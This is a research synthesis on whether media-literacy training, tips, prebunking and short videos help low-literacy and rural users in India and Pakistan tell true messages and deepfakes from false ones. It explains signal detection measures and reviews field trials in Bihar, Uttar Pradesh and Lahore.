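# Can verification training protect low-literacy populations from AI-generated audio and video?

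## What verification training is, and for whom it is meant

Verification training is any teaching that aims to help people judge for themselves whether a message, picture or recording is true or authentic. Governments, schools, charities and technology companies run it, often under the name "media literacy" or "digital literacy", and it can be as short as a page of tips or as long as a school course. UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, rolled out 26 such programmes in 59 countries between 2022 and 2023 (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, *Countering Misinformation Early*, 2025). Other defences against misinformation (false information, whether or not the sender means to deceive) target messages rather than the people who receive them. For example, fact-checkers publish corrections, and platforms label or remove posts.

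That person now also has to judge synthetic media, meaning audio, images or video that AI has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that falsely depicts a real person doing or saying something. Pothuru's *Deepfakes, cloned voices, and digital media literacy* reports that during the 2020 elections in Delhi, a deepfake of the politician Manoj Tiwari speaking Hindi and Haryanvi spread through thousands of WhatsApp groups. Before the 2024 general election, fake clips showed film actors asking for votes, and others have advertised sham medicines and investments. Pothuru adds that several studies found the fears about AI in the 2024 campaigns overblown, so villagers probably still receive more ordinary falsehoods than deepfakes on their phones.

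### A voice note on a shared phone

Suppose a family in a north Indian village has one smartphone. The husband owns it, and his wife uses it when he is at home. A voice note arrives in a WhatsApp group of relatives, forwarded by a cousin who got it from another group. In it, a local politician's voice warns that strangers are stealing children in the next village, though the politician may never have said this. Rumours of this kind have set off lynchings in rural India.

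On a public network, a moderator might tag the recording or take it down. But WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender's and recipients' phones can unlock them. The company cannot listen to the recording and so cannot mark it as false. Users have to check such stories themselves, as Nagawa points out in *The Perils of Social Media Politics*. India has a WhatsApp tipline for suspected deepfakes, but somebody has to suspect the recording before sending it in.

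In *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan*, Sohail, Hassan and colleagues (2025) interviewed adults on low wages who described themselves as low-literate. One of them said the proper way to check a story is to search for it on the YouTube channels of the big news organisations, compare several versions, and then decide. This takes 15 to 20 minutes, and hardly anyone does it. People more often asked an elder, an educated relative or a religious leader, or simply trusted whoever had sent the item, but the same relatives and friends also pass on false stories. The study included only 41 people, recruited through factories and households with domestic staff, so it is better evidence of how such people reason than of how many reason that way.

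Sharing a phone makes checking a message even harder, because the person who doubts it may not have the phone or may need permission to use it. The Digital Empowerment Foundation, a Delhi charity that trains rural women, surveyed some of them before its lessons began. Ahluwalia's *Rural Fact-Checkers for Community* reports that 70% relied on a family or community device, 34% had full control over their own access, and 5% used established fact-checking sites. The survey was small, its figures do not always agree (in some regions 68% had their own device), and it describes the charity's learners, not rural India as a whole. Still, the experience of one labourer, who lost money to a message that seemed safe "because it came from a known number", is probably common.

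### Low literacy and low digital literacy

Low literacy means difficulty with reading and writing, while low digital literacy means little skill or experience with phones, apps and the internet, whatever the person's schooling. A retired clerk with a first smartphone may read a newspaper every day but not know that software can copy a voice, and needs to learn what the technology can do. A young factory worker who left school at ten may find clips on TikTok easily but be unable to read the captions, and needs lessons and ways of checking that do not depend on text. Many people lack both kinds of skill, but a programme that helps one group may do little for the other. The teenagers whom Amar and colleagues taught in the Indian state of Bihar were in grades 8 to 12, so they had years of schooling, but only one in ten owned a mobile phone.

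The table uses official surveys to give a rough comparison of rural India and rural Pakistan. The Indian phone and internet figures cover people aged 15 and over in early 2025 and come from the Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation's *Results of Comprehensive Modular Survey* (2025). The Indian literacy figures cover people aged seven and over in 2023–24 and come from India Today NE's *India's rural literacy surges to 77.5 per cent*. The Pakistani figures cover people aged ten and over and come from the Pakistan Bureau of Statistics' *Household Integrated Economic Survey (HIES) 2024-25* (2026), which covered 32,000 households and ended in June 2025. Its literacy figures by sex are national, so the rural ones are probably lower.

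| | India, rural men | India, rural women | Pakistan, rural men | Pakistan, rural women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can read and write | 84.7% | 70.4% | 73% (national) | 54% (national) |
| Own a mobile phone | 80.7% | 48.4% | 66% | 24% |
| Used the internet in the last three months | 72.1% | 57.6% | 51% | 48% |

In rural Pakistan, twice as many women went online as own a phone, so at least 24% must have used a device other than their own phone. The gap looks smaller in India, but only about three quarters of the rural women who own a phone own a smartphone. Roughly 37% of all rural Indian women therefore own a smartphone, while 57.6% went online. Some basic phones can also connect to the internet, so the estimate is inexact, but about a fifth of rural Indian women seem to depend on another person's device. Across Pakistan, 57% of women used the internet and 54% could read and write, so some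 women are online but unable to read and write. Age matters as much as sex. Among Pakistani women, 74% of those aged 15 to 19 are literate, compared with 16% of those over 60.

Indian surveys give very different figures for internet use. According to The News Minute's *Women's internet use nearly doubles but access gaps remain*, the National Family Health Survey of 2023–24 found that 58.6% of rural women aged 15 to 49 had ever been online, which is close to the ministry's figure. The India Human Development Survey, with fieldwork between 2022 and 2024, found 30.1% among rural women aged 15 to 59. Differences in timing and wording may explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. Programme planners would do better to count phones and users in their own district than to rely on a national percentage.

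The survey with the lower estimate breaks internet use down by schooling. *The Evolving Landscape of Digital Inclusion in India* (Ganguly, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows that only 7.4% of Indians aged 15 and over with no education used the internet, compared with 79.2% of graduates. Even if the true figure is twice as high, most people who never went to school encounter online content when somebody else plays it to them. Among households that use digital services, 32% of those with no schooling have to ask someone outside the home for help, compared with 13.7% of graduate households.

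Audio and video matter more to people who read little, partly because those are the media they use. Among all connected Indian households, 66% watch films, serials or news online, while 11.4% use government services online. To understand a voice note, a listener only needs to know the language. One of the Pakistani interviewees preferred TikTok to YouTube because everything on it "seems easy to me". But the means of checking a recording are mostly written: the name of the source, the date, the caption, the fact-checker's article, the label that marks a clip as AI-generated. Someone who cannot read these has to judge the recording itself, by whether the face looks right and the voice sounds authoritative. "If it looks real, then it probably is," another interviewee said. That rule worked tolerably well when convincing recordings of known people were hard to fake.

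### Four kinds of programme

One-off training is a single session, ranging from a few written tips or a three-minute video to an hour-long visit from an instructor who demonstrates ways to verify a story. Repeated classroom teaching spreads the lessons over weeks or months, with homework and a teacher whom the pupils respect; the Bihar course had four 90-minute sessions across 14 weeks. Prebunking, or psychological inoculation, warns people about manipulation techniques before they encounter them, for instance with a short film or a game. An accuracy nudge is a brief prompt to think about whether something is true. It does not teach people how to tell, so it is not strictly training, but it competes for the same budgets and is far cheaper to deliver.

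The four rest on different assumptions about the learner. A nudge can help only people who can already spot a falsehood but fail to do so. Prebunking works only if people can recognise a trick once somebody has described it. Amar and colleagues designed their long course on the assumption that their pupils did not yet have the skills and needed time, repetition and company to acquire them.

### How a randomized field trial works

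Before-and-after surveys cannot settle whether such programmes work, because people who sign up for training are often more careful to begin with and may improve for reasons unrelated to the lessons. A randomized field trial assigns the training by chance, and people learn in their ordinary surroundings rather than in a laboratory. In Bihar, Amar and colleagues ran such a trial in 583 villages with some 13,500 pupils aged 13 to 18. A random draw decided which villages got the course on misinformation and which went into the control group, which was left untrained for comparison. Since the draw has no connection with wealth, schooling or party, the two groups should be alike on average at the start, and a difference at the end comes either from the lessons or from chance. Statistical tests estimate how likely chance alone would be to produce a gap that large.

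The control villages in Bihar also had lessons, in conversational English, which served as a placebo. Like the training, these lessons took up pupils' time and brought them into a government programme, but they taught nothing about misinformation. Without them, trained pupils might have done better than the control pupils simply because an official course had made them feel noticed or got them used to answering questions.

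At the end, everyone takes the same test. It usually includes both true and false items, because researchers want to measure discernment, the ability to tell them apart. A test with only false items would also reward scepticism, the tendency to call things false whether or not they are. Such scepticism is a real danger for people who encounter a lot of deception. One of the Pakistani interviewees said that after so many lies, "it becomes difficult to believe even the truth."

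Because every trial has its own test, researchers express the results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. With an effect of 0.3 SD, the median trained person scores higher than about 62 out of 100 untrained people, rather than 50. The main effect in Bihar was about this size, at 0.32 SD. A gain of this size is worthwhile in education, but trained people still make a great many mistakes.

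Not everyone who is offered a place attends. If researchers counted only the pupils who came, they would be comparing more motivated pupils with the whole control group, which would bring back the bias that the random draw removed. They therefore compare everyone assigned to training with everyone assigned to control, whether or not they attended. This is called an intent-to-treat comparison. If a course raises scores by 0.4 SD among those who attend, does nothing for the rest, and half of the people invited come, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.2 SD. This lower number is the relevant one for a funder, since any real programme will have absences.

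Some trials produce a null result, meaning an effect that cannot be distinguished from zero. Badrinathan (2021), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, gave people in India an hour of in-person training during the 2019 elections. In this trial of 1,224 participants, the training did not significantly improve their ability to identify misinformation on average, but it may still have had some effect. A trial that individually assigned 600 people to training and 600 to no training would almost certainly detect a true effect of 0.3 SD, but would miss one of 0.1 SD more often than not. A null result from a trial of this size is thus good evidence against a large benefit but weak evidence against a small one. A trial that assigns whole villages together, as in Bihar, needs more people for the same precision because neighbours tend to resemble each other.

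### The decision

An education ministry official, or a foundation with money for one project, has to decide which of these programmes to run, if any, and how much protection to expect from it. They could instead spend the money on something that requires less of the user, such as a tipline. Part of the difficulty is transfer, which means applying a taught skill to topics or formats the training did not cover. The Bihar course concentrated on health claims, and a person who has learned to doubt a miracle cure may or may not think to doubt a recording of a cousin's voice.

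Test scores also don't measure how much harm was avoided, and no formula converts a gain of 0.3 SD into a number of frauds that failed or rumours that died out. A gain of that size might well justify a course in village schools, but it would not justify a bank dropping its own checks on transfers by customers who had taken the course.

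## Measuring whether people got better at telling true from false

Suppose pupils in each of two programmes now believe 30% of the false messages in a test, down from 40%. One programme may have taught pupils to tell true from false, while the other only made its pupils more sceptical, which would lower their belief in true messages as well.

Psychologists separate the two outcomes with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements. It grew out of work on radar operators in the Second World War, as Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation*. Operators had to decide whether a blip on the screen was an aircraft or static. An operator who called every blip an aircraft would never miss one, but would also send up fighters when no aircraft was there. Judging an operator's skill therefore meant counting both how many aircraft they caught and how often they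 mistook static for an aircraft.

### The measures and their formulas

In research on misinformation, believing a true message usually counts as a hit and believing a false one as a false alarm. (Some authors, Stafford among them, turn this round and count a detected falsehood as the hit, so it is worth checking.) The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are simple shares:

H = true messages believed ÷ all true messages

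F = false messages believed ÷ all false messages

The obvious measure of discernment is H − F, the share of true messages people believe minus the share of false messages they believe. Many trials use it, but it can change when people become stricter about what they believe, even if they are no better at telling true from false. Signal detection theory separates the two effects. It assumes that each message seems more or less likely to be true, and that a person believes any message above some threshold. True messages seem likelier on average, but the two kinds overlap. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) shows this as two overlapping bell curves, with a movable line for the threshold. The distance between the curves measures skill, and the position of the line measures scepticism.

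The distance is d-prime, or d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 80% gives 0.84 and 40% gives −0.25, and any spreadsheet has a function for it. A d′ of 0 means that people believe true and false messages equally often. The position of the line is the response bias, c:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

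When c is 0, people doubt true messages as often as they believe false ones. A positive c means they lean towards scepticism, and a negative c towards belief.

Suppose a group believes 80% of true messages and 40% of false ones, which gives a d′ of 0.84 + 0.25, or 1.09. If the group becomes stricter and believes only 5% of false messages, but its d′ stays the same, it will believe only about 29% of true ones. The gap H − F then drops from 40 points to 24, and a researcher who looked only at this gap would wrongly conclude that the group's judgement had got worse.

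Researchers can learn more if people answer on a scale, say from 1 (not at all reliable) to 7 (very reliable). They first count every message rated 2 or higher as believed, then every message rated 3 or higher, and so on up to 7. Each cut-off yields its own F and H. Plotted with F along the bottom and H up the side, the points form a curve from the bottom left corner to the top right, which radar engineers named the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. The better people are at telling true from false, the more the curve bulges towards the top left. The area under the curve (AUC) adds up the slices between neighbouring points:

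AUC = ½ × Σ (Hₖ₊₁ + Hₖ) × (Fₖ₊₁ − Fₖ)

The AUC is the chance that someone rates a randomly picked true message above a randomly picked false one, with ties counting half, so 1 means perfect discernment and 0.5 means none. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham prefer it to d′ because it does not assume bell curves of equal width; if the widths differ, d′ changes when the threshold changes. But the AUC needs a rating scale, which may be unfamiliar to people with little schooling. With a yes-or-no question, the curve has only one point between its two ends and the area equals (1 + H − F) ÷ 2, which has the same weakness as the gap H − F. In a village trial, d′ and c from yes-or-no answers may therefore be the most practical choice, provided the researchers also publish H and F.

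### Two programmes compared

The table applies these measures to the two programmes from the start of this section. Before training, people believe 80% of true messages and 40% of false ones. Programme A lowers both by ten percentage points, while programme B lowers only belief in false messages. The last column shows how many mistakes people would make among 1,000 messages if 50 of them were false.

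| | True messages believed | False messages believed | d′ | c | AUC (from yes/no answers) | Mistakes in 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 | 0.70 | 210 |
| After programme A | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 300 |
| After programme B | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 0.75 | 205 |

Programme A only made people more doubtful, and their discernment stayed the same or fell slightly. Programme B improved discernment. Its c, which measures reluctance to believe messages in general, also rose a little, but this is not a concern because c always rises when people believe fewer false messages and just as many true ones.

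The number of mistakes people make depends on how common false messages are. Before training, people wrongly doubt 190 of the 950 true messages and wrongly believe 20 of the 50 false ones. After programme A, they believe only 15 false messages but doubt 285 true ones. Total mistakes rise from 210 to 300, and people doubt 19 more true messages for each false one they stop believing. A test in which half the items are false would not show this increase, because people would make 300 mistakes per 1,000 items both before and after the programme. The programme reduces total mistakes only where more than half of all messages are false.

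The 5% in this example is an assumption, and nobody has a reliable figure for the family WhatsApp groups of rural India. But if most of what people receive there is true, even a small rise in general doubt will lead them to reject more additional true messages than false ones.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If believing one cloned voice could lose a family its savings, and doubting a genuine call only means making a second call to check, then 19 needless doubts for each prevented fraud may be acceptable. If the true messages are vaccination notices or flood warnings, 19 is far too many. A funder therefore has to decide which mistakes matter before reading the results. Programme B makes the decision easier because it doesn't lead people to doubt more true messages, but it prevents only five mistakes in 1,000 messages, and people still believe 15 of the 50 false ones.

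### When people cannot tell at all

Suppose AI clones a voice so well that listeners can't hear the difference, and they believe 70% of genuine recordings and 70% of cloned ones. H equals F, so d′ is 0 and the ROC curve is a straight diagonal line. An instructor then warns them to be careful, and they believe only half of each kind. On a test containing only clones, they would appear to have improved by 20 percentage points. But d′ is still 0, and only c has changed, from −0.52 to 0.

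If 50 of every 1,000 recordings are clones, these listeners used to make 320 mistakes and now make 500. They would make the fewest, 50, if they believed every recording. A general warning can still be worthwhile when the frauds are costly enough, for the reason given above, but it cannot help anyone pick out the clones. To do that, a lesson has to teach people either a sign that clones have and genuine recordings lack, or a way to check outside the recording, such as ringing the speaker back on a known number.

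### How well people do without training

People do much better than chance with ordinary written news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 303 results from 67 papers, in which 194,438 people from 40 countries judged the accuracy of true stories and of stories that fact-checkers had found false. On average, people rated the true stories 1.12 SD higher, and true stories were rated higher in 298 of the 303 results. Among the roughly 42,000 people whose individual answers were available, 80% rated true stories above false ones. People doubted true stories somewhat more than they believed false ones, a scepticism bias of 0.32 SD.

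Pfänder and Altay infer that most people do not lack the skill to spot false news of this kind. If people still fall for it, they may not be paying attention or may have no reason to care, and training in spotting falsehoods will do little about either. Some experimental evidence supports this. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a pooled analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 people, found that financial incentives improved discernment without making people more sceptical. Since payment does not teach people to spot falsehoods, the participants must already have had some skill they were not using.

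This finding is weak evidence about villagers who have just begun to use the internet. Only 6% of the participants came from Asia and 2% from Africa, and nearly all of the studies took place online, so participants could use a web survey and, as a rule, read. Discernment was lower outside the United States (0.99 SD) than within it (1.22 SD). Most studies showed written headlines, sometimes with a picture, and being asked "how accurate is this?" put people on their guard in a way that a message from a relative does not.

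The scepticism that Pfänder and Altay found may depend a good deal on which stories researchers use. The false stories in their analysis mostly came from fact-checking websites, which may pick the more blatant cases. In three American papers that instead used fresh headlines straight from news outlets, people showed less discernment and erred towards belief. The analysis is strong evidence that people in general are not helpless at telling true from false, but weak evidence about a woman who hears a forwarded recording on her husband's phone. She may well lack the skill. The gains in Bihar suggest that pupils there had something left to learn, although a course can also produce gains by making pupils try harder.

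### Tips that cast doubt on accurate news

Programme A has a real-life counterpart. Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2024), in *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News*, randomly divided 1,200 American adults into three groups. One read general advice that Facebook had published in 2017, such as to be sceptical of shocking headlines. Another read a cancer charity's tips, which warned against health articles that are biased, overblown, written by amateurs, meant to sell something or based on research "too early to be useful". The third read no tips. Half of each group then judged the accuracy of 18 real cancer headlines, 12 of them accurate, and the other half said whether they would share them.

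People who saw no tips accepted 57% of the accurate headlines and 28% of the inaccurate ones, compared with 49% and 23% for those who had read the health tips. By the formulas above, d′ fell from 0.76 to 0.71 and c rose from 0.20 to 0.38, so the tips had made people doubt cancer news in general.

Lyons and colleagues suspect that the warning about early research was to blame. Many of the accurate headlines also reported early findings, such as a blood test that might speed up treatment, so the warning applied to them too. A tip improves discernment only if the sign it describes is more common in false messages than in true ones. Advice to distrust crackly voice notes would fail in the same way where people's cheap phones make genuine recordings crackle.

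The general tips did better. People who read them still accepted 57% of the accurate headlines but only 23% of the inaccurate ones, which gives a d′ of 0.92. With about 200 people in each group, that gain could be due to chance. The effect on sharing was clearer. The proportion of people willing to share fell from 23% to 14% for inaccurate headlines and from 28% to 24% for accurate ones.

In the group without tips, people with low digital literacy (those who said they struggled with basic online tasks) believed more of the inaccurate headlines and were worse at telling accurate headlines from inaccurate ones. The correlations were modest (0.24 and −0.19), and the participants were Americans in a survey panel, but the results suggest that a good average can hide weaker performance among the people who most need help.

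### Pooled analyses that contradict each other

After studying untrained people, Pfänder and Altay turned to the programmes. In December 2024 they registered a plan, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?*, to collect the individual answers from many trials and calculate the change in d′ and c for each trial. Their June 2025 slides, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, list 13 experiments, including Badrinathan's in India. Pfänder and Altay conclude that it is "not (yet) clear" whether such programmes help people tell true from false or just make them more sceptical.

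Other researchers have reached firmer but conflicting conclusions. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed data from five papers on two online games that teach the tricks of misinformation. Where the true and false items were comparable, the games did not improve discernment, but players judged more items false, whether or not they were. The pooled analysis of 30 experiments found the same pattern for media literacy training and psychological inoculation. But *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos both improved discernment without increasing scepticism.

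All of these analysts used signal detection theory, so they agree on separating skill at telling true from false from a general tendency to doubt. Stafford points out that the 33 experiments come from the research group's own work. If the false items were all unrealistically easy to recognise, for example, adding more experiments of the same kind would not fix the problem. Stafford still finds that the larger analysis makes inoculation look more effective than before. That seems fair, but a new programme in another language, for people with little schooling, could still breed distrust.

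### Faults to look for in a trial

Many trials include too few true items. Badrinathan's trial used twelve false stories and two true ones, and its main result covered only the false ones. With two true stories, a person's score on the true stories can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Recruiting more people makes the results for those two stories more precise, but reveals little about how the training affects belief in true news in general. Ideally, each person would judge a dozen or more messages, at least half of them true, and different people would see different selections from a larger pool. Lyons and colleagues did this with a pool of 60 headlines.

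The true items can also be too easy. In the first large study of *Bad News*, one of the two games, the researchers invented the false headlines but took the true ones from widely covered events. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, note that players rated these true headlines close to the top of the scale before playing. Ratings that high cannot rise much, which is called a ceiling effect. Such headlines also hide harm, because a player who has grown suspicious of all news will still believe a story that everyone knows is true. Belief in the false headlines then falls while belief in the true ones holds, so a programme that only makes people more suspicious appears to have improved their judgement. Organisers could run a short pilot with untrained people to find the items that nearly everyone gets right, and replace them.

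Political slant can also mislead. Pfänder and Altay found that people were about equally good at telling true from false whichever side a story favoured, but were much more sceptical of stories that went against their own side. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, treat this "myside bias" as a third factor, separate from skill and general scepticism. If most of the false items in a test favour one party and most of the true ones favour another, supporters of the second party can score well simply by believing stories that favour their side. The true items and the false items each need to be balanced between parties.

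Another weakness is that Lyons and colleagues asked people to judge the headlines straight after reading the tips, and they acknowledge that they did not measure how quickly the effects faded. An immediate test can overstate the benefit, because the advice is fresh and people can guess what the researchers hope to see, whereas a village learner has to remember it weeks later without being prompted. An immediate test can also understate the benefit. The analysis of 30 experiments found that gains in discernment appeared only after three to four weeks, together with a stricter threshold. A trial therefore needs at least one later test.

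Finally, many studies test people before and after the lesson with different sets of messages, and the second set may be easier. Seabrooke and colleagues recommend giving half of the participants the sets in reverse order, so that any difference in difficulty cancels out. When they did this with 150 Indian players of *Bad News*, they found none of the gain that an earlier Indian study had reported. An untrained control group that takes both tests is a further check. In one of the experiments that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, the control group's AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.86 without any training about misinformation.

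## One-off training by visit, tips or short video

One-off training is the easiest kind to pay for, because an interviewer can give it in a single visit and a phone company can send a page of tips to everyone on its network. Between April and July 2019, three research teams tested versions of it in the Indian states of Bihar and Uttar Pradesh and in Lahore, Pakistan. The two studies in India took place around a general election and found no average effect, either on phone owners in a city in Bihar or on people in rural Uttar Pradesh. The Lahore study found a small gain, but only for some of the people trained.

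### A home visit in Gaya

In 2018, pictures of mutilated children spread over WhatsApp in northern India as evidence of a kidnapping ring, and villagers in Meerut beat a young man they mistook for a kidnapper. The pictures came from a chemical attack in Syria five years earlier. Badrinathan designed the training in Gaya, a city in Bihar, with such falsehoods in mind, which attach a false story to a real photograph.

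Interviewers for the trial went to 85 randomly chosen polling areas and visited every tenth house. To take part, an adult needed their own phone, six months of working internet, and WhatsApp. Only 20% of households had such a person. Nearly everyone who qualified agreed, and the few who refused tended to be older women who suggested talking to a younger relative instead. Participants were 91% male with a median age of 24, and only six of the women were over 40. The trial therefore doesn't show how a woman who listens to messages on her husband's phone would respond, and it did not test the least connected people.

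Each visit lasted 45 to 60 minutes, including a survey of the person's background and beliefs, so the teaching took less than an hour. The interviewer first worked through two examples of reverse image search, which means giving Google a picture to see where and when it has appeared before. This may not help with pictures that AI has just made. The interviewer then gave a tour of Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site with a Hindi edition, and brought out a flyer with four false political stories that had recently gone viral. The interviewer explained why each story was false, gave the correct version and named the tool used to check it. The back of the flyer had six general tips, which the interviewer read aloud and explained before leaving the flyer with the person.

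A third of the participants got a flyer with false stories that favoured the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), and another third got one with false stories that harmed it. The remaining third, the control group, had a lesson on plastic pollution with its own flyer.

About two weeks later, after the vote but before the result was known, interviewers reached 1,224 of the 1,306 participants again. They showed participants the 12 false and two true stories and asked about each one, "Do you believe this news story is false?" The false stories included claims that cow urine cures cancer and that new banknotes contain tracking chips. The true ones were about the prime minister's radio show and an attack that had killed 40 soldiers in Kashmir.

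On average, people recognised 9.91 of the 12 false stories, and the training made no detectable difference. According to Badrinathan's *Online Appendices for Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, the estimated effect across all 14 stories was −0.013 of a story, with a standard error of 0.084. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so at best the training helped people classify about 0.15 more stories correctly. It did not reduce belief in the two true stories, which 78% and 95% of the control group recognised as true. It also did not change people's trust in WhatsApp news or their confidence in spotting falsehoods.

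### Tips read aloud in Uttar Pradesh

Facebook had shown users in 14 countries the tips that Lyons and colleagues tested on cancer news, and WhatsApp later printed a version in Indian and Pakistani newspapers. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, tested these tips on 4,907 Americans and two groups of Indians. One Indian group came from online survey panels, and the other was a random sample of voters from four constituencies in a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh. Both Indian groups got six tips in Hindi and then rated 12 headlines, half of them true, on a four-point scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate". The online group read the material on a screen, while interviewers read it aloud to the rural group because many people there could not read well.

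| | Online group | Rural group |
|---|---|---|
| People in the first round | 3,273 | 3,744 |
| College graduates | 76% | 6% |
| Use WhatsApp | 90% | 11% |
| True headlines believed | 63% without tips, 60% with tips | 72%, no significant change with tips |
| False headlines believed | 49% without tips, 44% with tips | 62%, no significant change with tips |

Guess and colleagues report that the tips improved the online group's discernment by 17.5% in relative terms. The absolute gain was small. The gap between the shares of true and false headlines that people believed grew from 14 to 16 percentage points, and d′ rose from 0.36 to 0.40 by the formula given earlier. The tips also made people a little more doubtful of true headlines, so if 50 of every 1,000 messages were false, the online group would make about 402 mistakes with the tips and 376 without them.

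Guess and colleagues did a similar calculation for Americans, using records of the sites that people visited. They estimated that the tips would raise the share of correct judgements from 62.9% to 64.6%, because Americans mostly read well-known outlets, which the tips did not lead them to doubt. That reasoning is hard to apply to a family WhatsApp group, where messages often come without an outlet's name.

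Only 28% of the online Indian group could answer all the questions about the tips, compared with 66% of the Americans. If the tips affected only that 28%, they must have reduced belief in false headlines by about 19 percentage points among those people, which is a large effect. But people who read tips carefully are likely to be more motivated, so this estimate does not show what would happen if everyone understood the tips.

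In the rural group, the tips' effect on belief in false headlines was close to zero, and significantly smaller than in the online group. The tips improved the online group's discernment, or ability to tell true headlines from false ones, by 0.063 points on the four-point scale. The effect in the rural group was 0.057 points lower, with a standard error of 0.039, so chance could account for the gap. The trial therefore gives good evidence that tips read aloud did not change what villagers believed, but it can't establish that the villagers' discernment improved less than the graduates', because the graduates improved so little.

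The two groups differed in schooling, internet use and how they received the tips, so the trial can't show which of these differences mattered. Guess and colleagues found that the tips had similar effects on WhatsApp users in both groups, but the estimate is imprecise because only about 400 people in the rural group used WhatsApp. If the effects were similar, unfamiliarity with online news may have been a greater obstacle than being unable to read, and many of the villagers may have had no use yet for advice about social media.

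### A short video in Lahore, with and without feedback

For *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions*, Ali and Qazi (2021) chose 150 areas, each 100 metres square, in low- and middle-income parts of Lahore and recruited five people from different households in each. They gave everyone in an area the same treatment to keep neighbours from passing the lessons on to the control group. Fifty areas got a video, fifty got the video plus personal feedback, and fifty got neither.

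Half of the 750 participants were women, and the most common level of schooling was grade 12. Nearly all used WhatsApp, and 63% could read English posts. So they had less online experience than people on survey panels, but few can have been unable to read. Interviewers showed them printed screenshots of real social media posts and played a recording of each in Urdu, so that nobody's score depended on reading the post. Each person first judged three true and three false stories.

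The three-minute video, also in Urdu, explained what fake news is, why people make it and what harm it does. It then described three warning signs: a missing or unreliable source, poor quality (altered images, bad language, lots of emojis), and biased or provocative content. In the feedback group, the interviewer also used printed cards to go back over the three false stories from the first test. The interviewer told people whether they had judged each story correctly and, even when they had, pointed out the signs that it was false.

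The researchers tested everyone again with new stories after about a week, and again four to six weeks later. The video alone had no significant effect. People who also received feedback were 0.14 SD better at identifying false stories than the control group, which puts the median person at about the 56th percentile of that group. The gain was 0.12 SD in the first test and 0.15 SD in the second. With true and false stories counted together, the gain was 0.076 SD, significant only at the lenient 10% level.

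That smaller figure raises the question from the previous section of whether people had become more discerning or just more doubtful. The feedback group called 59% of all stories fake, compared with 54% in the control group. Ali and Qazi simulated people in the feedback group calling stories fake at random. To match the actual gain on false stories, the simulated people had to call 75% of all stories fake, and they then did much worse on the true ones. This rules out blind guessing. But people with some skill who merely became stricter would also do better than the simulated guessers, so the simulation does not rule out a general rise in scepticism.

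Men got better at recognising false stories and did not become more doubtful of true ones. Women did not get significantly better at recognising false stories and became more likely to reject true ones, so the training did them more harm than good. The women had as much schooling as the men, and more of them could read English posts (69% compared with 57%), but they were less used to the technology. For example, 75% of women could connect to Wi-Fi or mobile data, compared with 91% of men.

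Digital skill seems to matter. People who scored high on basic digital literacy gained almost twice as much as the average, while those who scored low gained 0.07 SD, which could be chance. But skill doesn't fully explain why women became more doubtful. After the feedback, the more skilled women recognised more false stories than the less skilled women but rejected true ones about as often. A programme for women who are new to the internet therefore needs to include practice with true stories. The feedback in Lahore covered only false ones, which may have taught people that the right answer is usually "fake".

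When explaining their judgements, people who had received feedback were also more likely to mention the source and less likely to mention what they already believed. But they were no more likely to say they would search online about a story, and less likely to say they would discuss it with friends or family. Less discussion could slow a rumour, but where people check stories by asking a relative, it could also mean fewer chances to hear a correction.

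The feedback worked better on false stories about health, food and personal safety than on political ones. The control group missed 42% of the false stories on these everyday topics, compared with 27% of the others. Health and food are promising subjects for a short lesson because people have more to learn about them and may be less attached to their opinions.

Fifteen months later, Ali and Qazi phoned the participants to ask about Covid-19. The groups' beliefs did not differ overall, perhaps because government campaigns had already informed nearly everyone. Among people who had not already heard a given false claim, the feedback group did 0.09 SD better, again significant only at the 10% level. The feedback group also reported trusting and using official sources more. These results are encouraging, but the first comes from a subset of the data and the second is self-reported.

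### Why the two Indian trials found no average effect

In Gaya, people were already good at the test. Six of the 12 false stories were each believed by fewer than 10% of people, so the training could hardly reduce belief in those. The question asked whether each story was false, and 12 of the 14 were, which may also have raised scores. Still, people missed about two false stories each, so they had some room to improve. In Uttar Pradesh, people believed 62% of the false headlines, and the tips still had no effect. High scores may have hidden a small benefit in Gaya, but they can't explain the lack of effect in Uttar Pradesh.

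The Gaya and Uttar Pradesh trials were probably large enough to detect a large benefit. Scores in Gaya had a standard deviation of about 1.6 stories, so the largest plausible gain, 0.15 of a story, is about 0.1 SD. The rural sample in Uttar Pradesh was three times as large. Neither trial can exclude a gain of a few hundredths of an SD, but a gain that small would make a programme that sends interviewers to people's homes poor value. The Lahore comparisons between men and women, and between more and less skilled users, involve small groups, so finding no effect in them is weaker evidence that none exists.

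The Gaya test was also sensitive to how interviewers ran it. Each interviewer used one of three fixed story orders, and the order (or the interviewers who used it) accounts for about a quarter of the variation in scores, while training accounts for almost none. Organisers of a new trial should have every interviewer use several orders, and check early whether some interviewers are recording much higher scores than others.

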